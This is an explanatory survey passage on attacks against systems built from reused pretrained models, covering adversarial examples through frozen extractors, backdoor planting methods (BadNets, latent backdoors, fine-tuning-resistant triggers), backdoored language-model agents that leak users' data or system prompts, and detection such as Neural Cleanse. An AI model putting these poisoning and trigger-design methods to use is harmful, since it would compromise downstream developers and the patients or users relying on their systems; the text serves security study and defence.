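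The test failed on the traffic-sign and flower models, whose later layers had changed. That failure is still useful to an attacker, who learns that the system is probably harder to attack and can look for another. The test also requires the system's scores, so it would not work on a service that returned only its top answer.

Wang and colleagues tried the whole procedure on models they built from companies' tutorials. Google's cloud tutorial used Inception-v3 with the extractor frozen, and its sample code had no setting to change this. The test identified the 2015 weights, and the attack then succeeded 96.5% of the time with a perturbation limit of only 0.001. The attack succeeded 99.4% of the time on a model built with Microsoft's toolkit with the extractor frozen, although Microsoft's default was to fine-tune every layer. The researchers attacked no real customers and told all three companies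 before publishing.

### Attacks that need less information

The attack above needs a picture from the target class, which an intruder trying to pass a face or voice check may not have. In *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, Rezaei and Liu (2019) avoided this requirement by making images that drive one number in the extractor's output to about 1,000 and keep the rest near zero. The class that gives that number the largest weight then gets a very large score. The system reports that class with high confidence because softmax turns a large gap between scores into a probability near 1.

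Rezaei and Liu made adversarial images from the public model alone, without any knowledge of the system under attack. A model that recognised five people identified 87.8% of these images as one of them with at least 99% confidence. With 20 people the figure was 79.2%. An attacker could therefore make one set of images for a popular pretrained model and try it on every system built from that model. The images did not have to look like anyone, and some started from a blank picture, so they would not fool a human guard.

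*Headless Horseman* (Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues, 2020) also assumed an attacker who knows the extractor but not the system's classes. The attack used the pretrained model's original ImageNet classifier as a stand-in for the private one, and altered each picture to push it towards a different ImageNet class. This raised the error rate of a downstream model, which sorted small pictures into ten everyday classes, from 22.1% to 66.2%. Random noise of the same strength raised it to 44.4%, so about half of the increase did not depend on the attack's design.

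Wang and colleagues had tried a similar approach in 2018, using a standard white-box attack on the pretrained model's own classifier, but fewer than 0.3% of the images fooled the downstream models. One possible reason for the difference is that their method looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary in the old classifier, which has little bearing on how the new one classifies images.

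Arakelyan and colleagues tested the problem on a much larger scale. They trained 352 image classifiers from 21 public pretrained models, or backbones, using four datasets. Some classifiers kept the backbone frozen and others were fully fine-tuned, and each had one or three new layers on top. They treated each classifier as a victim and attacked it with images made on other classifiers from the same backbone, for about 20,000 comparisons. This let them measure how much less effective an attack is when the attacker doesn't know a particular detail of the victim's training.

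The attacks lost the most effectiveness when the attacker didn't know whether the developer had frozen the extractor. Not knowing the dataset had the second-largest effect, and the number of new layers hardly mattered. Full fine-tuning made these attacks much weaker, in line with the 2018 results.

They also tried an attack that uses the backbone alone. It changes a picture x, within a limit on each pixel, so as to increase

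1 − cos(f(x), f(x̃))

where f is the backbone, x̃ is the altered picture, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional to each other and falls as they diverge. The attack needs no target, since it only pushes the picture's features away from where they started. Arakelyan and colleagues found that it beat almost all the attacks made on other classifiers, worked on fine-tuned victims as well as frozen ones, and often came close to a full white-box attack.

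They also report that it beat a strong black-box attack, but they allowed the black-box method only ten queries per picture, while by their own account such methods usually need at least a thousand. The result shows that the public backbone is very useful to an attacker who can send few queries, but not that it is better than a black-box attack with enough queries.

The backbone-only attack also did less well against detectors that tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. In *Backbone is All You Need*, Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) tried it on detectors built on frozen backbones. It fooled those based on CLIP and Swin about half the time, and one based on DINOv2 28% of the time. Shifting a picture's features in an arbitrary direction is apparently not enough when the system responds only to signs of fakery.

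Musso and colleagues got much better results by giving the attacker a rough idea of the task. The attacker collects 10,000 real and 10,000 fake pictures, trains a small layer on the public backbone to separate them, and alters images to cross from one group to the other. This succeeded 100% of the time against CLIP, 99% against Swin and 56% against DINOv2. A white-box attack, in which the attacker knows every weight of the detector, succeeded 100%, 100% and 62% of the time, so keeping part of these detectors private gave them almost no protection.

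*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) returns to targeted attacks. As in the 2018 attack, the attacker picks a target picture and alters other pictures so their features match the target's. The main improvement is speed, because the attacker trains a separate network that immediately produces suitable noise for any new picture. The older method had to solve a new problem for every pair of pictures. Lei, Yang and colleagues call theirs the first targeted attack on pretrained encoders (another word for feature extractors), which is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' results on faces.

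Lei and colleagues tested ten encoders. When the attacker developed the attack on one set of images and the victim worked on another, average success ranged from 61% to 99%. Fine-tuning gave the victim little protection, with average success between 84% and 100% on six fine-tuned encoders. Lei and colleagues attribute this to the weights hardly changing. Most of these encoders were small networks trained on tiny images, but attacks on a version of CLIP also had success rates of 89% to almost 100%.

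### Defences and what they cost

Wang and colleagues tested two defences. One, which they call dropout, deletes a random share of a picture's pixels before classifying it, does this three times and takes a majority vote. It relies on the attacker's changes being delicate, and an owner can add it to a finished system. The other retrains the downstream model to answer correctly while keeping its internal representations different from the public model's. The gap between the two models' representations at layer K, summed over the training pictures, must exceed a chosen threshold.

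| Defence | Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Targeted success after | Untargeted success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, about 40% of pixels | Faces | 98.55% | 91.4% | 30.3% | 92.47% |
| Dropout, 2% of pixels | Irises | 88.27% | 51.93% | 55.5% | 100% |
| Retraining | Faces | 98.55% | 95.69% | 30.87% | 91.45% |
| Retraining | Irises | 88.27% | 91.0% | 12.6% | 94.83% |

Retraining is clearly better than dropout. It lowered the face model's accuracy by about three percentage points, compared with seven for dropout, and made the iris model slightly more accurate. It also prevented the test from identifying the pretrained model. However, training the face model took about two hours instead of several minutes. Dropout is also weaker because an attacker who expects it can include random deletion when preparing the image.

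Neither defence did much against untargeted attacks, which still succeeded more than 90% of the time. This may be tolerable for a face lock, because an intruder needs to pass as a particular person. The defences are much less useful for a two-class mole classifier, because any misclassification gives the attacker the only other label.

Wang and colleagues also suggested building several downstream models on different pretrained models and combining their predictions by vote, but did not test this. They noted that other researchers had already defeated such ensembles, in a setting without model reuse, by designing images to fool all the members at once.

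Some attacks are easy to detect from the extractor's output. In Rezaei and Liu's experiments, the largest number that the extractor produced for any normal face was about 47, while their attack images produced 1,000, so a system could reject any image that produces a number far above 47. When they kept the number down to 200, the attack almost stopped working. This check takes little computation, but it may turn away some genuine users, and it would not catch an image that imitates the features of a real photograph.

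Another approach is adversarial training, in which the developer makes adversarial examples and trains the model to classify them correctly. This tends to reduce accuracy on normal pictures. Gen-AF, a 2024 method for pretrained encoders, raised accuracy under attack from 35.58% to 62.28% but cut accuracy on normal pictures from 81.99% to 68.69%. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) reports these figures and proposes a method called ZePAD to avoid the trade-off.

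ZePAD runs three encoders side by side. Two are different public encoders that the developer has adversarially trained, and the third is trained locally by the developer on normal pictures only. The system weights each encoder's answer by its confidence, so an encoder that gives its top class a probability of 90% counts about six times as much as one at 50%. ZePAD relies on the local encoder being most confident about normal pictures and the other two about altered ones.

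For encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and downstream models built for the same dataset, average accuracy under attack rose from 22.4% to 78.3%, while normal accuracy stayed at about 93%. "Zero-sacrifice" is true only on average, since one of the eleven encoders lost almost four points of normal accuracy. On some other datasets, normal accuracy rose by 10 to 30 points, but much of that gain probably came from training new networks on the developer's own images, which would help with or without an attacker.

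The defence also loses some of the benefit of reuse, because the developer has to train one encoder, retrain two more and run all three on every picture. In these tests, the attacker prepared images against one public encoder and tried to cause any wrong answer. A targeted attack designed against all three encoders would be a harder test.

### Do systems built on one model fail together?

Wang and colleagues started from the broader hypothesis that centralised training makes all the models built on a few public ones easier to attack. They compared the problem to a flaw in a popular software library, which exposes every program that uses it. A flaw in a pretrained model is harder to fix, however. Programs can simply install a corrected library, but a new feature extractor produces different numbers, so every developer would have to train a new classifier to go with it.

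For systems that share a frozen extractor, the hypothesis follows almost directly from the mathematics. If f(x′) equals f(x_t), then g(f(x′)) equals g(f(x_t)) for every classifier g. A mole photograph altered so that its features match a melanoma's would get the melanoma's answer from every clinic that used that extractor, whatever each had trained on top. The weakness can also extend across different kinds of task. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) presents an attack on the structure of CLIP and similar networks that is not tailored to any one task. It disrupted classification, captioning, image search, object segmentation and depth estimation.

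An adversarial example "transfers" if it was made to fool one model but also fools another. Earlier studies had found that around 30–70% of examples transfer, and many researchers took this as proof of a serious threat. The main objection comes from *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021), which argues that the average rate is little help in predicting whether a particular image will work, and that many real attackers cannot risk failure. For example, someone trying to get past an airport's face recognition would not accept an 80% chance of success if failure meant arrest.

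One study tested how predictable transfer is when the attacker knows the victim network's structure, training method and data but not its weights. It used a network trained to recognise handwritten digits and 100,000 adversarial examples made against it, 100 for each of 1,000 pictures. The examples were then tried on 100 more networks that differed from the first only in their random starting weights. Whether an example transferred still varied from network to network, and it depended much more on the original picture than on the particular noise added. The study concluded that predicting whether a given example will transfer is practically impossible without the victim's weights.

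Reuse removes much of the uncertainty that this argument relies on, although the argument is a good one for models that people train separately. Developers who start from the same public file have the same starting weights in the copied layers, and if they freeze those layers, the attacker has the exact weights that Katzir and Elovici assume are secret. The attacker can measure how close the match is and practise on classifiers they build themselves, much as Musso and colleagues did with their substitute layer. The attacker still doesn't know the victim's margin for error, which is 2.12 in the example above. Even against the face model, about one targeted attempt in 14 failed, which could still deter the traveller at the airport but would not deter someone who can submit pictures to an online service under a false name.

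The objection is stronger for systems that have heavily fine-tuned a shared pretrained model, and stronger still for systems built on different models. Musso and colleagues note that earlier tests of fake-image detectors found limited transfer between different types of network. When Lei and colleagues made images against one encoder and tried them on others with the same structure, the success rate ranged from under 4% to almost 100%, depending on the pair. These encoders were trained separately, so the highest rates show that two systems can share a weakness without sharing a model file.

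Adversarial examples built on one model often have a success rate well above zero against models that other groups trained separately, which makes it harder to say how much of the danger comes from reuse. That rate is the fair baseline for comparison. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) makes a related point that whether AI models agree with each other too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. Reuse makes these attacks more reliable, but training every model from scratch would not end them.

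Researchers have also studied whether shared models make the same mistakes when nobody is attacking them. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises two influential papers. In 2021, Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that when many decision-makers use the same scoring rule, their errors coincide, which can leave society worse off than if each used a noisier rule of its own. Bommasani's team later found evidence that systems with shared components tend to reject the same people. Raghavan has since become more sceptical. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan argue that a quick analogy with crops is not enough to show that using one algorithm everywhere is bad, and they doubt that doing so makes people more likely to be shut out everywhere.

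Their argument concerns decisions such as hiring and lending, and it applies only partly to security. Ordinary errors occur without anyone seeking them out, while an attacker searches for an input that makes the model fail and can then use it repeatedly. A shared model can also pass on its robustness. Even with full white-box access, attackers fooled the DINOv2 detector only 62% of the time, against 100% for the other two, so a field that standardised on a more robust backbone could be safer than one in which every team picked its own.

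## Backdoors that survive reuse

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Adversarial examples, by contrast, work on models that nobody has tampered with. A backdoor's trigger can be a pattern, such as a sticker on a road sign, or one particular input, such as a certain photograph of a mole. An attacker might plant a backdoor in a copy of a popular pretrained model and upload the copy to a model hub.

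Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, define a backdoor by comparing the attacker's model with the one that honest training would have produced. The attacker's model has to meet two conditions:

- Its accuracy on the user's own test data is at least a\*, the lowest accuracy the user will accept.
- For every input x that contains the trigger, its answer is l(x), which differs from the honest model's answer.

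Here l is a rule the attacker chooses, such as "read every stop sign as a speed limit". In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer is enough. When a developer adapts the model to a new task, the downstream model must meet both conditions by doing the new task well and still failing when the trigger appears. This is harder to achieve because the attacker doesn't control the new data or training.

A backdoor attacker can choose a convenient trigger, such as a yellow Post-it note, and train the model to respond to it, whereas an attacker using adversarial examples has to find a weakness the model already has and work out a change to the input that exploits it. Gu and colleagues compare adversarial examples to bugs in honestly trained models. They expect backdoors to remain a threat even if those bugs are fixed, because neural networks are meant to recognise particular properties of an input and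 respond differently when they are present.

A backdoor also differs from an ordinary error in that someone chose it and can trigger it at will. For example, a mole classifier with a backdoor might usually be right but call any mole benign if there is a small blue square in the corner of the picture. Testing on normal pictures will reveal ordinary inaccuracy, such as getting one mole in five wrong, but not the backdoor, since none of the test pictures contains the square.

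### From American to Swedish road signs

Gu and colleagues planted their backdoors by poisoning the training data. They added the trigger to copies of training pictures, gave the copies wrong labels, and trained the network on both the copies and the originals. In a test on handwritten digits, the trigger was a single bright pixel in the corner. The network misread over 99% of the digits with the trigger, while its error rate on normal digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

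They then backdoored a model that recognises American stop, speed-limit and warning signs, using triggers about the size of a Post-it note. The model classified more than 90% of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. When they stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

BadNets tested whether a backdoor could survive reuse by adapting a backdoored traffic-sign network to Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting developer might. The original network gave a random wrong answer for any sign with a yellow square. The adaptation froze its convolutional layers and trained three new final layers on clean Swedish pictures.

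| Swedish model built from | Accuracy on normal signs | Accuracy on signs with the yellow square |
|---|---|---|
| Clean American model | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored American model | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored model, trigger signal multiplied by 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The backdoor survived but was much weaker. The American model correctly classified only 1.3% of signs with the square, while the Swedish model correctly classified 61.6%. Gu and colleagues had found groups of units in the last convolutional layer that activated only when the square was present. Because that layer stayed frozen, the same units also activated on Swedish signs with the square. But the new final layers were trained without the square, so they had not learned any particular response to it.

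An attacker can strengthen the signal by multiplying the weights that feed those units. Multiplying them by 20 reduced accuracy on signs with the square to 45.1%, about 25 percentage points below the clean model's accuracy on such signs. This is the 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract. The change also made the model about four points less accurate than the clean one on normal signs, which a careful developer might notice. Even with the stronger signal, the attacker could not choose which wrong answer the Swedish model gave.

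### Making Inception-v3 misread one photograph

Ji and colleagues gave the attacker that choice and tested the attack on a small version of the skin-lesion classifier. They joined Inception-v3 to a new classifier and fine-tuned the system on images from a public archive, which they sorted into malignant, melanocytic (growths of pigment cells) and epidermal (growths of the outer skin). The system reached 77.2% accuracy, which is only moderately good, since always answering "melanocytic" would have scored about 64%.

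The attacker wants the system to put one patient's photograph in a chosen wrong class, for example to report a malignant lesion as epidermal. This photograph is the trigger, and the attacker never alters it. Instead, the attacker alters Inception-v3, using only the photograph and a reference picture from the desired class. They don't know what classifier the developer will add, what data the developer has or how the fine-tuning will work. In outline, the method is as follows:

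1. Make noisy copies of both pictures, leaving the parts that matter most for classification intact.
2. Run the copies through the feature extractor to find the features that matter most for each picture.
3. In one layer of the network, calculate how a small change to each weight would affect those features. Pick out the weights that would move the trigger's features towards the reference picture's while hardly affecting the reference picture itself.
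4. Change those weights slightly, and repeat from step 2 until the trigger's features stop moving.

Step 2 gives each feature a score, s = μ/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature's value across the noisy copies. A feature with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 8, while one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 4 scores 1. A high score means the feature is strong and noise barely affects it, so a classifier is likely to rely on it.

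Step 3 keeps the tampering hard to notice. Changing a weight can affect how the network processes every picture, and the attacker has no patient data to measure the damage, so the effect on the reference picture serves as a rough substitute. At the best setting, a weight qualified only if it was in the top 5% of its layer for effect on the trigger and the bottom 5% for effect on the reference picture. A 1% cut-off left too few weights to change, and the success rate fell to 76%.

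Ji and colleagues tried the attack on 100 photographs that the clean system had classified correctly. It succeeded 98% of the time, and the wrong answers had an average confidence of about 87%. Accuracy changed by 0.1 percentage points on ImageNet and 0.3 points on the skin images. The 0.3-point change is about two pictures in a test set of roughly 650, and training the same clean model twice could easily produce a difference that large.

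The attack also worked despite choices that the attacker could not control. When the developer fine-tuned every layer, the success rate settled at around 96% after 400 or more passes through the data. When the developer put a different classifier on top of the altered extractor, the success rate was 99% with an extra fully connected layer, 94% with a residual block (a group of layers with a shortcut around it) and 80% with a convolutional layer. About 73% of the altered models worked with all of these alternatives. When the attacker targeted ten photographs at once, all ten fooled the system in 90% of attempts, and accuracy on skin images fell by 1.2 points.

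### Why so small a change is enough

Ji and colleagues attribute the attack's success to large networks having room to memorise individual pictures. In a network with more than 20 million weights, an attacker can move the boundary between two classes around one picture and leave it almost unchanged elsewhere. They tested this on a face recogniser by removing half of its filters. The full network was 13.3% more accurate than the reduced one, and the attack's success rate on it was 28% higher. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because removing filters also made the network worse at recognising faces.

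They also explain why the attack works with classifiers the attacker has never seen. Most developers put a simple classifier on top of the extractor, and its scores change roughly in proportion to the features. If the altered extractor gives a malignant lesion features like those of an epidermal one, almost any reasonable classifier will label it epidermal. A more complicated classifier might respond less predictably, but it would need more training data, which developers who reuse models usually lack.

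The choice of layer matters too. In a speech recogniser, Ji and colleagues found that planting a backdoor in the early layers required large changes that damaged accuracy, while fine-tuning easily overwrote changes close to the output. The middle layers were the best place for the backdoor.

The main limitation is that the attacker needs the exact photograph in advance. Noisy copies of it also fooled the system, but these were generated by computer from the same file. A new photograph of the same mole, taken at another angle and in different light, would be a much harder test. The attack is therefore better suited to someone who can submit a prepared file, such as a person making a false insurance claim, than to someone who wants to harm a patient at their next appointment.

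The experiment was also small. Ji and colleagues had 3,239 skin images, while Esteva's team had 40 times as many and sorted them into 757 classes. It is unclear whether fine-tuning on that much data would change the weights enough to remove the backdoor.

### Backdoors for classes that do not exist yet

A trigger that works on any picture would be more useful to an attacker than one tied to a single photograph. BadNets had such a trigger, but tied it to the original model's output classes, which the developer replaces when reusing the model. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) solved this problem in *Regula Sub-rosa* by tying the trigger to features inside the network. They call the result a latent backdoor.

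Suppose an attacker knows that a company will adapt a public face recogniser, trained on celebrities, to recognise its own staff. The attacker wants to pass as one employee, who is not a celebrity and so is not among the model's classes. The attack has four steps:

1. Collect some pictures of the employee and of other people, and retrain the public model with the employee as one of its classes.
2. Design a small square that, when added to any face, produces features close to the employee's at a chosen layer K.
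3. Adjust the model's weights to make the match closer, while keeping its answers on normal pictures correct.
4. Put the original last layer back, so that the employee no longer appears among the classes.

In step 3, the training program minimises

ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ·D(F_K(x̃), φ)

The first term is the usual loss for the model's output F(x) when the correct label is y. In the second term, x̃ is the picture with the square added, F_K(x̃) is layer K's output for that picture, and φ is layer K's typical output for pictures of the employee. D measures the distance between these two outputs, and λ sets the weight given to that distance.

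No test of the published model's answers can reveal the backdoor at this stage, because the model has no answer that corresponds to the employee. The company completes the backdoor by accident when it adds the employee as a class, because training teaches the new final layers to connect the employee's features with the employee's name. The model produces the same features for a face with the square on it, so that face gets the same name. Wang and colleagues' attack on frozen layers also relied on matching features, but they had to alter each picture separately, whereas this attacker alters the weights once and can then use the same square on every picture.

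In tests by Yao and colleagues, the attack succeeded every time on faces, irises and traffic signs, and 96.6% of the time on handwritten digits, using at most 50 pictures of the target. For faces, a single picture gave an average success rate of 92.4%. Accuracy on normal inputs barely changed in three of the tasks, but the downstream face model's accuracy was 91.8%, compared with 97.4% when it was built from a clean model.

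They also tested the attack under more realistic conditions. Using smartphone photographs of American stop signs, they planted a backdoor in a model that recognised German signs, and it worked every time after they adapted the model to American signs. Another test assumed an attacker who wants to impersonate a future president and plants backdoors for several leading politicians before the election. With nine targets in one model, the success rate was still 60%.

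Similarly, an attacker could alter an ImageNet model so that a small mark produces the features of a harmless mole, then wait for someone to build a skin-lesion classifier from it. ImageNet has no classes for skin diseases, so the altered model's outputs would not reveal the backdoor. But the attack works only if the developer freezes the right layers. Yao and colleagues planted a backdoor at layer 14 of a 16-layer face model, and its success rate dropped to 0% when the developer's training changed any earlier layer. Esteva's team fine-tuned every layer of Inception-v3, which would probably have removed such a backdoor.

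Attackers can make a backdoor more likely to survive by publishing recommendations on which layers to freeze. A developer with few pictures has good reason to follow them, since accuracy fell when Yao and colleagues retrained more layers on the same small dataset. Planting the backdoor earlier in the network would make it harder to remove, but when Yao and colleagues tried this, it worked badly because the early layers' outputs were too large to match with their data and computing power.

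### When ordinary fine-tuning removes a backdoor

Fine-tuning on clean data changes a network's weights to reduce errors on the developer's examples. If the trigger never appears in those examples, the backdoor causes no errors to correct, so it disappears only if the weights it depends on change for some other reason. This helps explain why fine-tuning every layer removes some backdoors but leaves others, such as the one in Ji and colleagues' altered Inception-v3, almost intact.

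How well a backdoor survives fine-tuning can depend heavily on the type of network. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes a backdoor in the final, fully connected layers of three image networks. The researchers fine-tuned those layers for 20 passes over clean pictures equal in number to 1% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate stayed above 99% for two of the networks but fell from 93.5% to 40.3% for the third, ResNet-18. On photographs of house numbers, the success rate for ResNet-18 fell to 3.1%.

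Accuracy on normal pictures was a poor guide to whether the backdoor was gone. One backdoored network started at 74.1% accuracy, compared with 80.2% for a clean model. A single pass of fine-tuning raised it to 79.1%, so a developer could easily have concluded that fine-tuning had repaired the model, even though the attack still worked.

An attacker can also prepare for fine-tuning. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) found that the success rates of earlier attacks often dropped to 1–3% when the developer fine-tuned the whole network on a task very different from the original one. In their own method, the attacker first simulates the developer's work by collecting pictures for a similar task and fine-tuning several copies of the pretrained model on them. The attacker designs a trigger that works on all the copies, then trains the published model on the normal task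 and the backdoor together. Finally, the attacker trains the model further so that another class outscores the attacker's target class by a set margin whenever the trigger is present. This suppresses the backdoor until the developer's fine-tuning restores it.

Jin and colleagues found that learning the normal task alongside the backdoor was critical. This probably matters because the developer's training then has less to change. The method worked less well on CLIP than on ResNet-50, and they suggest this is because CLIP's internal features shift more during fine-tuning.

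One of their tests resembles the skin-lesion example. The model detects tumours in microscope slides, and the trigger makes it output "no tumour". They fine-tuned a backdoored ResNet-50 on slides from three hospitals and tested it on slides from a fourth. With the trigger, it output "no tumour" 91.9% of the time. This figure overstates the attack's effect because many slides had no tumour. Among slides that did contain one, the trigger changed a correct output to "no tumour" 71.8% of the time.

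By that stricter measure, the best earlier method scored 63.3%, so fine-tuning had not removed every older backdoor. But the latent backdoor scored only 1.9%, even though it appeared to succeed 57% of the time by the looser measure. With only two classes, an attack that does almost nothing can appear to succeed half the time.

The new method had a much larger advantage on aerial photographs. The attacker prepared the backdoor with one collection, and the developer fine-tuned the model on another that also had "parking lot" as a class. The trigger made the model label 87.5% of other pictures as parking lots, compared with 17.9% for the best earlier method. The attacker still has to guess the developer's task well enough to collect suitable pictures, and Jin and colleagues do not claim that the attack works on unrelated tasks.

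### Language models and agents

Developers reuse language models in much the same way, including as agents that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and customer databases. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors that made agents send users' private information to an attacker's server, then trained the agents further on clean examples. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used the length of the input as a trigger, so the text itself contained nothing suspicious. Once the input passed a certain length, the model revealed its system prompt, the private instructions a company gives a model it deploys.

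| Backdoored model | Further clean training | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-service agent, half of its training examples poisoned (Boisvert and colleagues) | Up to 5,000 examples of airline service and general tool use | Above 90% |
| Web-browsing agent, a quarter of its examples poisoned (Boisvert and colleagues) | Thousands of examples from the original dataset, without the poisoned ones | 100% |
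| Customer-service agent, 5% of its examples poisoned (Boisvert and colleagues) | Reinforcement learning on 200 shop-service tasks | 99.6% |
| Coding model that reveals its system prompt (Wen and colleagues) | Sorting news articles by topic | About 40% |

The results differ partly because the clean training differed in how closely it resembled the original task. Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service agent moved from shops to airlines but kept using tools, and their web agent saw more of the same kind of data. Wen and colleagues moved their model from writing code to labelling news, where the right output is a short category name. Training a model to answer every input with a category probably weakens a backdoor that makes it write out its instructions. The backdoor still worked in about two out of five attempts, and the model labelled news almost as well as one without it (91.55% against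 91.68%).

The share of poisoned examples may matter as well. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning far less than half the data. In the customer-service setting, Boisvert and colleagues found that 40 poisoned examples had no effect, 80 gave a success rate of about 1%, and 100, or 2.5% of the data, gave 97%. An attacker who trains and publishes a whole model can poison as much of the data as they like, so 50% is realistic there. But results at 50% are weak evidence about an attacker who slips a few bad examples into another group's dataset.

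The reinforcement-learning result suggests that a backdoor doesn't always need heavy poisoning to last. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results instead of showing it correct answers. Here the agent earned its reward by completing the customer's task, which it could do while leaking data. Three passes of training raised its success rate on normal tasks from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the backdoor's success rate only fell from 99.7% to 99.6%. The clean tasks contained no trigger, so the agent never lost a reward for leaking.

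These experiments cannot separate the effects of poisoning, the amount of training and the distance between tasks, because all three varied at once, along with the models and the planted behaviour. A fairer test would plant one backdoor and change one factor at a time. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) comes closer to this by planting backdoors in a language model with poisoned film reviews, fine-tuning the model on clean reviews, and then training it on programming and mathematics problems.

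That paper also presents P-Trojan, a backdoor designed to persist. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) explains that the attacker picks trigger words for which learning the backdoor and learning the normal task push the model's internal numbers in similar directions. Clean training is then less likely to undo the backdoor. The 2026 paper's own tests on software-engineering agents also suggest that how an attacker trains a backdoor affects how well it survives.

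Backdoors in agents sometimes disappear. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, ran 115 experiments on one eight-billion-parameter model, each starting with a backdoor that almost always worked. Further fine-tuning erased the backdoor in about 56% of cases. In the rest, it survived, weakened, or changed so that the old trigger set off a different action. When the model started with two to four backdoors, the same kind of fine-tuning erased only about 36% of them.

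Huang and colleagues taught the model a second backdoor, with a trigger they knew, to see whether it would displace the first. Teaching a new response to a trigger probably disturbs an old backdoor more than training on clean customer-service examples would, so 56% may be too optimistic for a developer who simply fine-tunes a downloaded model for their own task.

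## Finding and removing a backdoor

A developer who downloads a pretrained model usually lacks the publisher's training data but has the model's weights and a small set of correctly labelled examples. With these, the developer can try to detect whether the model has a backdoor, reconstruct the trigger that activates it, and remove the backdoor. Removal doesn't require detection first, so a cautious developer could clean every downloaded model.

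### Neural Cleanse

The best-known detection method dates from 2019 and works by reconstructing the trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, start from the idea that a trigger is a shortcut. If a mole classifier calls any picture benign once it has a small blue square in the corner, then changing a few dozen pixels is enough to move every picture into that class. Moving every picture into a class that has no backdoor should take a much larger change. The method has three steps:

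1. Choose a class, and search for the smallest pattern that makes the model put nearly all the clean pictures in that class.
2. Repeat this for every class.
3. Compare the sizes of the patterns, and flag any class whose pattern is abnormally small.

A pattern consists of a set of colours, Δ, and a mask, m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Adding the pattern to a picture x gives

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

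so a mask value of 0 leaves a pixel alone and a value of 1 replaces it. For each class y, the program looks for the m and Δ that minimise

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

Here ℓ is the usual training loss, which is small when the model's output f(x′) is class y, and |m| is the sum of the mask values, roughly the number of pixels replaced. The program adjusts λ as it runs so that the final pattern is small but still works on more than 99% of the clean pictures.

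The rule for "abnormally small" uses the median size and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from that median. *BELT* (2023) gives the formula as

index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The method flags a class if its pattern is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. Here is an example with invented sizes for a skin classifier with five classes:

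| Class | Size of smallest pattern | Distance from median | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign mole | 15 | 75 | 5.1 |
| Melanoma | 80 | 10 | 0.7 |
| Carcinoma | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Wart | 95 | 5 | 0.3 |
| Eczema | 110 | 20 | 1.3 |

The median size is 90 and the median distance is 10, so the index for benign moles is 75 / 14.826, or about 5.1. The method flags that class as the likely target of a backdoor.

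The same rule cannot flag a backdoor in a classifier with only two classes, such as one that sorts moles into benign and malignant. The median then lies halfway between the two pattern sizes, so both are equally far from it and the index is always 1 / 1.4826, or about 0.67, however small one of the patterns is.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored image classifiers. All six had an index above 3, while the clean versions were below 2. In the traffic-sign model, the real trigger was a white square of 16 pixels, and the reconstructed one had a size of 14.7 and appeared in the same place. In a face model whose attackers had designed the trigger to excite particular units, the search found a different shortcut, a pattern less than a tenth of the size of the real trigger.

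The method also raised false alarms. In a face recogniser for 1,283 people, it flagged the backdoor's target class and 23 clean ones. Wang and colleagues argue that these false alarms do little harm, because the flagged classes are easier to attack and repairing them reduced accuracy by less than 1%. But *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) reports that the threshold of 2 sometimes gives very high false-positive rates. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows one cause, which is that some unpoisoned classes have a pattern that works almost perfectly as a trigger. On a standard set of small images, the pattern for the class "airplane" looked like an airplane.

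*BELT* wrongly describes a model with an index above 2 as more than 95% likely to have a backdoor. The 95% refers to how unusual the pattern's size is. The chance that the model has a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and a scanner wrongly flags 5% of clean models, scanning 1,000 models will produce about 50 false alarms and at most one correct alarm.

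### Backdoors that reconstruction misses

An attacker who knows about Neural Cleanse can make the trigger larger, so that its size no longer stands out. Wang and colleagues found that their method stopped detecting square triggers on traffic signs once the trigger covered more than about a fifth of the picture. It also failed when more than eight of the 43 classes had backdoors, because small patterns were then no longer unusual. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* points out that methods like Neural Cleanse assume a fixed pattern of pixels, and so miss triggers such as a change in a picture's style.

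Neural Cleanse cannot find Yao and colleagues' latent backdoors in the public model, because it searches only for patterns that make the model predict an existing class, and the target class has not been added yet. The developer can run the search after adding that class, but when Yao and colleagues tried this, the reconstructed trigger was very different from the real one. They suggest that the search fails because it works backwards from the network's final output, while the attacker altered the features at a middle layer.

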